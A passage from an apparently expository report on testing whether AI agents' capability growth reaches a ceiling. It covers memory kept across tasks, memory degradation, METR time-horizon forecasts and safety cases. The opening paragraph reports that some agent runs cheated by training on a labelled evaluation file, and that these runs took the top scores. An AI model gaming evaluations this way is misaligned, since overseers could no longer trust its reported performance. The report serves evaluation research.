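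The agent must not be able to reach the probes during deployment either. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file or by calculating features from the data being scored, and these 10 runs included the seven highest scorers. Even the legitimate gains depended partly on the year of the data, as the delivered models kept only about a third of their improvement on flights from the following year.

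### A plan to make before collecting data

1. State the claim, including the danger threshold, the amount of deployment experience it covers and whether it concerns one agent or future copies too.
2. List the rival curves. Include at least one without a ceiling that slows as much as the agent is likely to, and try a range of parameters for each curve.
3. Run a small pilot with several independent runs in random task orders, repeated attempts and, if a model grades the answers, more than one grader. Use it to estimate the four sources of noise.
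4. Test the same saved checkpoint twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. Then give a copy some notes that are known to help, to confirm that the tests can detect a real improvement.
5. Simulate complete sets of runs from each curve, with the estimated noise and its correlation between checkpoints. Fit all the rivals to every simulated set, and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion.
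6. Compare plans of equal cost. Try a longer window first, then more runs, and add probe tasks or attempts only while they still reduce the error noticeably.
7. Fix the probe set, the exclusion rules, the equivalence margin and the stopping point. Keep a second set of tasks sealed, and use it only at the first and last checkpoints, on copies of the agent.
8. If the simulations show that the affordable plan would usually be inconclusive, narrow the claim before starting, for example to the next 2,000 deployment tasks instead of the next 20,000.

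## Experiments with memory kept across tasks

Even well-planned checkpoints can show only that an agent's curve has flattened, not why. The reason matters because an operator can remove some causes and restart the growth. There may be nothing more to learn from the tasks, the agent may have run out of capacity to store or read memories, or repeated rewriting may have damaged the memory. The underlying model may also be unable to use more experience. Researchers have studied all of these causes, but few of their experiments took enough measurements to show the shape of a growth curve.

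### Tasks with nothing more to teach

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may have learned nearly everything useful in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent runs on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. It divides records of earlier attempts into sub-tasks and stores each as a procedure, which lists a goal, the conditions required beforehand, the actions to take and the conditions expected afterwards. When a new procedure closely resembles a stored one, the agent merges the two. It also counts how often each procedure succeeds and fails, and discards those that are unreliable or seldom used. It extracted 187 distinct procedures from 2,851 training records.

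The researchers varied the maximum number of procedures in the store and measured success on household layouts that were absent from the training records:

| Maximum number of procedures | 25 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on unseen layouts | 64.1% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

The paper describes this growth as logarithmic and also reports that it saturates, but logarithmic growth does not saturate, because it adds the same amount with every doubling. Here the two doublings from 25 to 100 add about 10.8 points each, the doubling from 100 to 200 adds 4.7, and the step from 200 to 300 adds nothing.

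Performance levelled off because the agent had only 187 procedures to store. That left 13 of the 200 slots empty, so adding more slots could not help. Forouzandeh and colleagues attribute the slight decline at 300 slots to redundant procedures, but the decline is only 0.2 points, which is less than one task even out of all 274 in the test set.

The researchers conclude that the household tasks have a finite complexity and that the agent had discovered it. That is plausible for a simulation with only six types of chore. But the test varied the store size while always using the same 2,851 records, so it does not show what more experience would add. It also gives only one success rate for each store size and does not compare how well different curves fit the results, so it cannot distinguish a ceiling from slow growth. A better test would keep the store size at 300 and build the memory from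 700, 1,400 and 2,800 records. If the number of distinct procedures stopped rising as records were added, the agent would probably have little left to learn from the chores.

Even then, 90% would be a ceiling only for this design. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to combine procedures into longer plans, success on unseen layouts fell to 78.4% with the same tasks and records. A better way of combining procedures might raise it above 90%.

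More storage or computing power cannot remove this cause, but a change in the work may. Asawa and colleagues built a task that offers more to learn over time. The agent uses 90 scans to map which radio channels are in use. Five wide channels dominate the first 30 scans, four narrow ones begin to appear in the next 30, and all 13 channels are active in the last 30. An agent that had mapped the first five perfectly could stop improving before scan 30 and start improving again at scan 31, with no change to its model or memory system.

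### Too little storage or reading

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* puts its proposal about scarce resources into a formula. Let E be the agent's experience, B its storage capacity, R the amount of memory it may read per query, and U the computing budget for writing and maintaining the memory, each divided by some reference amount. The lowest error that any memory system of a given class can achieve is then roughly

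ε = ε∞ + max(a₁·E^(−α₁), a₂·B^(−α₂), a₃·R^(−α₃), a₄·U^(−α₄)).

The model and the tasks determine ε∞, the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The other constants are positive and would have to be estimated from experiments. Each term shrinks as its resource grows, and the largest term corresponds to the scarcest resource. The paper presents the formula as a hypothesis and illustrates it with synthetic curves.

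Suppose the running agent follows H, the bounded power law with a ceiling of 69.9%, for as long as experience is its scarcest resource. It then scores 39.9·t^(−0.2) points below the ceiling, where t is the number of tasks in hundreds. Suppose also that its present storage would leave a gap of 20 points if storage were the only limit, and that this gap is inversely proportional to the square root of storage (α₂ = 0.5).

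| Storage | Score at which growth stops | Deployment tasks needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Present amount | 49.9% | 3,200 |
| Twice as much | 55.8% | 17,900 |
| Four times as much | 59.9% | 101,000 |

With its present storage, the agent's curve becomes completely flat after about 3,200 tasks. A change-point test and an equivalence test could both correctly confirm this, but doubling the storage would restart growth. With slightly more than four times the storage, the agent would eventually pass the 60% danger threshold.

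The exponent α₂ determines how much storage this takes. The paper's derivation covers a simple case in which each query needs one stored item, and the i-th most popular item attracts a share of queries proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1. If the agent stores the K most popular items, the share of queries it cannot serve is the sum of the remaining items' shares, which falls roughly as K^(−(s−1)), so α₂ = s − 1. Halving the unserved share takes four times the storage if s = 1.5, but 32 times if s = 1.2.

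How much storage an agent needs also depends on what it is learning. The paper proposes that the storage needed to maintain a given performance grows as E^ν. For unrelated facts, ν is about 1, because each new fact needs its own space. For example, keeping the error rate on unrelated yes-or-no facts below 10% takes at least 0.53 bits per fact. When experiences share rules or skills, ν is smaller, and when the same few task structures keep recurring, storage needs can level off. The 187 household procedures may be an example. The same agent could reuse less from database queries, because column names differ between databases.

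The paper's measurements test only parts of the hypothesis. In one experiment, a system answered 1,540 questions about 10 long conversations by searching the stored text. Its F1 score measures word overlap with the reference answers. Raising the reading limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved that score by 0.89 points when the system had stored an eighth of each conversation and by 3.82 points when it had stored everything. The 95% interval for the difference between these improvements is 2.1 to 4.0 points.

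This supports the idea that too little storage limits how much extra reading helps. It also counts against a smoother version of the formula that adds the terms instead of taking the largest, under which extra reading would help equally at every level of storage. But the questions only test whether the system can find old information, so they don't show whether experience makes it better at new work.

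The only measurements of gain against experience come from the Mem0 tests, in which the memory first helped the agent and later made it worse. Lack of storage did not cause the decline, because the memory levelled off at 3,858 tokens, well below both limits tested (8,192 and 32,768). Condensing the memory every 16 or 64 dialogues cut it to about 1,800 tokens, but the final gains were still negative.

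No term in the formula grows with experience, so the formula cannot produce such a fall. The fall does not refute the formula, which describes the best memory system of its class, because Mem0 is only one system. But an evaluator has to assess a particular system, and the formula does not predict how far that system will fall short of the best. The experiment reports gains at three checkpoints after training began, from two batches of three task orderings, and fits no growth curves. These data are too sparse to estimate the exponents or find a ceiling.

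### Memory that gets worse as the agent rewrites it

Many memory systems use a language model to condense records of past attempts into general lessons and to revise those lessons as new records arrive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated revision can destroy the benefit of having a memory. In a text-based simulation of science experiments, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth and last update, at every memory size they tried. In a simulated web shop, the score of an agent that condensed its records into workflows fell from 0.64 with 8 records to 0.20 with 128, no better than with no memory.

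Their clearest experiment used 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with 100% accuracy without memory. The model wrote lessons from these same puzzles with the correct solutions in front of it. When it revised the lessons after every puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round. When it condensed all the puzzles together in each update, accuracy was still 100% after 50 rounds. Since the puzzles and solutions were the same, neither hard tasks nor misleading records can explain the fall. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the experiments show accuracy, not failure, near that level.)

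Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles:

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Memory after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Memory after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The right-hand column exaggerates the damage. The researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without memory, so the first row had to be 33. Some of those successes may have been luck and would not recur in any second set of runs. The fall in average accuracy from 55.1% to 38.5%, which is about seven times its standard error, does not have this problem because both figures come from runs with memory.

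The damage occurs because models group experiences that do not belong together, leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies, and draw rules that are too narrow when the tasks are too alike. Mistakes in early lessons then influence later revisions. In ALFWorld, revising the memory batch by batch gave scores 17 to 38 points lower than condensing the same records in one pass, and scores declined faster when batches mixed different kinds of task.

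An operator can remove much of this cause by keeping the original records. In the web shop, a memory of unmerged records remained effective as it grew. On a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 66% of the time without memory, 73% with all its individual records, and between 65% and 68% with three methods that wrote general lessons. One of those methods reached 76% when it also had the correct answers. In the puzzle experiments, agents that could choose what to do with each record mostly kept it unchanged, and they were twice as accurate as agents forced to condense everything. But records accumulate for as long as the agent works, so an operator who avoids rewriting them will eventually reach the limits on how much can be stored and read.

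A curve that rises and then falls is nearly level around its peak. If an evaluator had stopped the science experiment after 25 updates, the last few checkpoints could have looked like a plateau, although the decline was about to begin. None of the usual growth curves, bounded or unbounded, turns downwards, so an evaluator who compared only those curves would have missed the decline. An operator could restore the memory saved at the peak, so the decline does not limit what the agent can do.

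These experiments compare ways of managing memory and do not test which growth curve best fits the results. The ten-run experiment has only two reported points after learning began. That is enough to show that a memory has deteriorated, but not how high the curve would have risen otherwise.

Memory stored in a model's weights can deteriorate for a related reason, since all the lessons share the same numbers. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that errors stay low until a load ratio passes some critical value:

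ρ = I / (κM).

Here I is the information to be retained in bits, M is the number of memory parameters, and κ is the number of bits that one parameter can hold, which other researchers have estimated at about 2. The critical value depends on how the system writes to memory. In published results that the paper collects, one editing method began to erase earlier knowledge after about 1,400 successive edits to a 6-billion-parameter model, but it could make 10,000 edits to the same model in a single batch. Many small updates did more harm than one large update, as was also the case with written lessons.

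Using more computation when writing to memory can also help. In a synthetic test with a very small memory, exact recall of 96 stored pairs rose from 32.6% to 88.4% when the system took five optimization steps per write instead of one. But the paper found no study that varied both the size of the memory and the load on it, so the proposed ratio remains untested.

### Gain over a sequence of tasks

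Asawa and colleagues tested whether agents learn in six domains, whose tasks share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. Domain experts checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help. Each agent worked through a sequence of problems in the stateful condition and the same problems in the reset condition. The last column of the table describes the system with the highest overall gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context.

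| Domain | Problems in sequence | What the agent can learn | Gain over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist | Builds steadily |
| Software repair | 19 | How two codebases are organised | Small throughout |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which factors affect survival | Small throughout |
| Database queries | 40 | How the tables encode their data | Present mainly because the reset score often drops to zero |
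| Poker | 120 | The opponents' fixed strategies | Small throughout |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and effects of price | Appears by the third problem and then holds |

Only the sales forecasting scores look like a conventional plateau, and the scoring scale may be part of the reason. A perfect forecast scores 1, and this system averaged 0.83 with memory and 0.43 without. So close to the maximum, the score would have levelled off even if the agent had kept improving at the same pace on a logit scale.

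The researchers compared twelve combinations of model and memory system. The simplest approach, here called plain context, keeps the whole conversation in the model's input. A notepad system has the model keep notes instead, Mem0 extracts and retrieves short memories, and ACE updates a "playbook" after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress long conversations automatically. The table gives each system's gain as a percentage of the largest gain it could achieve, with 95% intervals where the researchers ran it five times.

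| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | Claude Code 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2 ± 5.9; Codex 14.6; ACE 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | – |

The best system therefore captured about a quarter of the available gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This holds for the top result and most comparisons within a model. However, Mem0 did as well as plain context on GPT-5.4, and the notepad had a higher average gain than plain context on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain context works only while the history fits in the model's input, and these sequences are short compared with months of deployment.

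The intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each reset condition only once and did not account for the error in that run. This error could be large. At poker, GPT-5.4 without memory won between 81 and 142 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets) over the same 120 hands, depending on which of four memory systems' reset versions it ran in. Different instructions may account for part of this range, but it is as wide as the largest gain any system achieved at poker, about 59 big blinds. The worst result, a loss of 202 big blinds for Sonnet with a notepad, is less likely to be noise.

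Gain also depends on changes in the environment. For instance, some tables change their names and formats after the twentieth database question. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change separately from the gain on later problems. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no gain on those first problems, so they had to relearn after every change. An agent like this could learn quickly between changes and still show a flat average over the whole sequence.

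In some cases more storage would not have helped, because the agent had stored the relevant information but did not use it. By the fifteenth disease study, one agent had seen studies that measured family history, education and protein levels. The new study lacked those variables, so the agent should have drawn on the earlier studies for 28 of the 36 patient groups. Instead, it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate.

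This benchmark is good evidence that memory can improve an agent's work and that current systems miss most of the possible gain. It cannot distinguish a ceiling from slow growth. The researchers did not fit growth curves or retest agents on a fixed set of probes, so each point on a gain curve comes from a single problem, averaged over five runs with memory and one without. For the running agent, distinguishing H from a logarithm took about 28 runs, each with 200 probes at 20 checkpoints.

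### The model and the harness

A memory that has stopped helping one model may still help another. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control over their own memory in a coding harness and tested them on grid puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
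| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model's score rose and then declined, so letting the agent manage its memory is not a reliable remedy. The size of the decline is uncertain because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores and so tends to be too high. If each score rests on 50 puzzles, as in the paper's other tests on unseen puzzles, its standard error is about 6 to 7 points. The table does show that the possible benefit differs between models. GPT-5.5 gained at most 2 points from a memory of its own experience, while GLM 5.2 gained 22.

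A stronger model can gain more or less than a weaker one. With plain context, Gemini 3 Flash gained much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the six-domain benchmark. When a memory holds fixed knowledge, a larger model may already have much of that knowledge and so gain less from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites an experiment that attached the same memory module to models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The module reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10.24 for the smallest model and 2.39 for the largest.

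An agent's performance depends on the model that writes its memory as well as the one that reads it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a memory for ALFWorld and then had a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, continue updating it. All three models that used the memory then succeeded less often. The experiment shows that a good memory can deteriorate after an operator switches to a cheaper model, but it does not separate the effect of a weaker writer from that of repeated rewriting.

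An operator can remove a limit that comes from the model by replacing the model. In the formula for scarce resources, this changes ε∞, which changes the ceiling. An evaluator who finds a plateau with one model therefore cannot assume that the plateau will remain after an upgrade.

*Continual Learning Exam* found that the harness can make as much difference as the model. The exam has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. Agents keep their memory across all 120 tasks while their weights stay frozen. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two separate runs. The first allowed one submission per level, and the second allowed another submission after feedback. In the second run, the six models tested with both the Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw harnesses completed an average of 28.2% of levels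 with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2% in the first run and 47.7% in the second.

None of these figures measures a gain from memory, because the exam has no reset condition. The higher scores in the second run don't isolate the effect of memory either, since they combine the effects of feedback and an extra attempt.

The results by level can also mislead. In the second run, the median share of tasks passed fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth, which may look like learning that runs out. But the exam counts a level as passed only if the agent has also passed every earlier level, so the share can never rise. For Opus 5 in the first run, it is more informative to ask how many of the agents' attempts succeeded among the tasks that reached each level:

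| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks reaching the level | 120 | 95 | 59 | 45 | 30 |
| Tasks passing it | 95 | 59 | 45 | 30 | 24 |
| Success rate | 79% | 62% | 76% | 67% | 80% |

These rates don't decline steadily, but they aren't evidence of learning either, because only tasks the agent handled well reach level 5, and the number of requirements per level increases.

Grading errors may also cause scores to level off well below 100%, even for a perfect agent. A submission passes only if a grading model accepts every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. The grading model agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent and equally common on correct items, it would pass only about 42% of flawless submissions. The true figure is likely to be higher, because errors probably cluster in difficult submissions.

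The exam's main results give completion by level, not by position in the sequence of 120 tasks, so they do not show how performance changed as agents gained experience. Plotting completion by position would not be enough, because every agent did the tasks in the same order and a series of hard tasks would look like a plateau. With one run of each kind, no runs that reset the memory and no fitted curves, the exam cannot distinguish a ceiling from slow growth. The paper suggests comparing these results with runs that clear the memory before each task. Opus 5's first run took about 33 hours and cost $411, and one run with the memory cleared should cost roughly the same. Repeating both conditions in several random task orders would show how the gain from keeping memory changes with experience.

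## Plateau forecasts drawn from successive AI models

None of these memory experiments produced a plateau forecast that later checkpoints could test. METR's time-horizon series allows such a test, but it doesn't track memory. Each point is a different model plotted by release date, not one agent gaining experience. Newer models have new weights and were usually trained with more computing power. Some researchers argued that the series was nearing a ceiling, and developers then released more models, so the series can show how well people infer a ceiling from a short record.

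METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do most of the tasks first, and their times set each task's length t. METR then fits each model's successes and failures with

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. ln h rose almost linearly with release date, so h grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019.

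### Why METR did not forecast a ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new values, gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. METR says a logistic fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It also says the left side of a logistic looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

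The second reason is stronger, and it weakens the first, because a logistic curve that still looks exponential fits the data nearly as well as an exponential does. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's 2025 paper estimated a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. But if the data can't locate a ceiling, this estimate doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

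### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted their own sigmoid to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point, where growth in minutes per month peaks, came out at 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau soon was at least plausible.

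They do not report the ceiling, γ, but a reader can estimate it because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for the models released just before and after the inflection date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was between these two values at the inflection point, the ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

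The inflection date depends on the scale. On METR's logarithmic axis, the same curve has no inflection point, because the growth rate of ln h, δ₁(1 − σ(δ₁d + δ₂)), falls from the start. By 6 June 2025 that rate should have halved, making the doubling time twice as long as in the early years. The ceiling is the same on either axis.

### What the fitting errors show

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other:

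h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)).

The factor b stands for the base model and r for reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. For models without reasoning, the r term drops out. The paper tries sigmoids, exponentials and flexible splines for b and r, and compares all the curves by their mean squared error on the models used to fit them. The errors must be in squared minutes, because in squared hours even the smallest would be larger than the horizons.

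| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of sigmoids | success on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product of splines | success on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Product of exponentials | success on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

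The single sigmoid has a large advantage here because it is the only curve fitted to minimise the error in the table. That error also depends mostly on the newest models. A 10% miss gives an error of about 188 squared minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 0.25 for a model with a 5-minute horizon.

The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A product of exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero. If both had been fitted to the same target, the product's error could not have been larger, yet it is more than eight times as large. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer a model with a ceiling.

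Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that their models have more parameters and that they did not test any of the models on new data, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They also say nobody can rule out either alternative from the data alone. Their abstract is less cautious and states that the data do not support exponential growth. The ICML 2026 conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed.

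Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a plateau follows if no further technology arrives. Well before its inflection, σ(x) is close to e^x, so a product of k sigmoids grows like e^(kx). Each factor stops contributing to growth as it passes its inflection, and after the last one the product levels off. They leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough will come.

### What later models scored

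| Model | Added by METR | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 h | not stated |

Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model before Opus 4.5, although METR had published the value for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on their preprint. That value is above the estimated ceiling, but its interval also includes values well below the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), lies entirely above the ceiling.

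The comparison is not exact because METR moved to a larger task suite in early 2026, which can shift every model's estimated horizon. If the new suite raised horizons by half, the equivalent ceiling would be about 5 hours. METR's main estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would still be far above that, so the single sigmoid very probably levelled off too low.

The evidence against the two-technology model is weaker. The model put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 6 hours for June 2026. Since the model places the midpoint of growth from reasoning in that month, its ceiling should be at most about twice that horizon, or 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours four months earlier, but the task suite had changed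 and the interval around its estimate is wide, which leaves room for doubt.

The original exponential forecast was also too low. For February 2026, the seven-month doubling gives about 4 hours, not much above the sigmoid's ceiling. METR's intervals usually extend a factor of two in each direction, so one new model could hardly have separated the two forecasts if either had been right. One model was enough only because growth was faster than both. Cotra, who works at METR, had also guessed too low. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought that was much too conservative.

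### Four trends with the same past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the newer suite, examined which growth trends are consistent with the data. It assigned each model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, plus a random amount because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. A model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The analysis considered four possible trends in ability over time. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

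| Trend in ability | Parameters | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
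| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The leave-one-out scores of the four trends differed by at most about 6 points, so the author treats the trends as fitting equally well. A METR researcher replied that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the full record back to 2019. When the author added the older models, the scores differed by at most about 3 points, although none of the smooth trends fit a bend in the record well.

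A curve with a ceiling fitted as well as the others, which undermines METR's first reason for rejecting a logistic. But this fit does not support Ge and colleagues' ceiling, because the saturating trend levels off in ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, while their sigmoid levels off in minutes and has a different shape. The reanalysis also estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months under the linear trend, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The interval excludes seven months, which is consistent with the acceleration that Epoch AI found on three of its four capability measures.

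As the author says, the intervals in the table are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. The leave-one-out score is also a weak test of forecasts, so an equal fit doesn't show which trend would best predict later models.

### How long should a trend last?

If the data cannot show which curve is right, a forecaster needs another starting point. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the next model's result did not match Ge and colleagues' forecast. He proposes Lindy's Law as a default for processes that nobody understands, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the start of the current trend to 2019 and estimates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

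That figure follows from a Pareto distribution in which a trend of age t ends within the next s years with probability s/(t + s), or 2/9 here. The result depends on the choice of trend. Reasoning models began in September 2024, so their trend was about a year and a half old in early 2026, and the same formula gives a 57% chance that it ends within two years. Ge and colleagues' argument is about reasoning, and Lindy's Law doesn't determine whether 2019 or 2024 is the right starting date.

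*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, but not stop. It attributes the recent growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, to developers rapidly spending more on reinforcement learning. Once that spending makes up a sizable share of all computing costs, it can no longer grow faster than the total. Tracking how developers divide their computing budgets could test this explanation directly.

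### When a test suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solved every task, raising the horizon estimate h would always improve the fit, so the data would give only a lower bound and no best estimate. Plotting several such models at 16 hours would create a plateau that comes entirely from the tasks. Gaps in testing can also create a false plateau, because METR does not measure every model and a chart of the longest measured horizon stays flat until METR adds a model with a longer one.

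Just below that limit, the estimate depends heavily on the slope β. Suppose a model solves 60% of 8-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 15.7 hours if β is 0.6, but 11.2 hours if β is 1.2. Failures on very easy tasks pull β down, because the formula gives them almost no chance of happening. In March 2026 METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. Progress could therefore seem to slow as successive models become more reliable on easy tasks.

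METR also tested how other choices affect the value for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves for success against task length | up to 35% lower |
| Leave out the public tasks | 40% lower (7 h 11 min) |
| Treat tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | about 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | about 25% to 40% lower |

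The second row comes mostly from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where success went from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. The last row reflects how little METR knows about its longest tasks. Many have only an estimated human completion time, and METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because these estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

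Leaving out the public tasks and correcting the task lengths lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. That is still above the sigmoid's estimated ceiling of about three and a half hours, but close enough that the change of suite could affect the comparison. These corrections reduce the newest values most, so they also make the recent trend less steep. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its fitting procedure, a penalty that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. Removing it lowered the recent values by up to 20%.

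The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve linking human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If models improved at a constant pace, their horizons would therefore grow quickly through that range and then appear to slow down. The growth since o3 took place above 30 minutes, so this flat region cannot explain it.

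### Longer tests and real work

METR has since added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from METR's newer tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

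A separate METR investigation covered one developer, Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The acceleration began four months after Ge and colleagues' estimated inflection point.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such tests reveal little about ordinary work. He points out that the 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

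The same agents can seem to be improving quickly at one level of reliability and to have nearly stopped at another, so both descriptions can be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two ranges, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period, because β fell from 1.0 to 0.66. These are rough figures from two pairs of percentages, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks used.

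## Whether a plateau supports a safety claim

A developer who wants to deploy an agent because its scores have levelled off needs more than a well-fitting curve. Safety engineers typically justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to develop them from the start of a project until they decommission the system.

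### What an inability argument has to show

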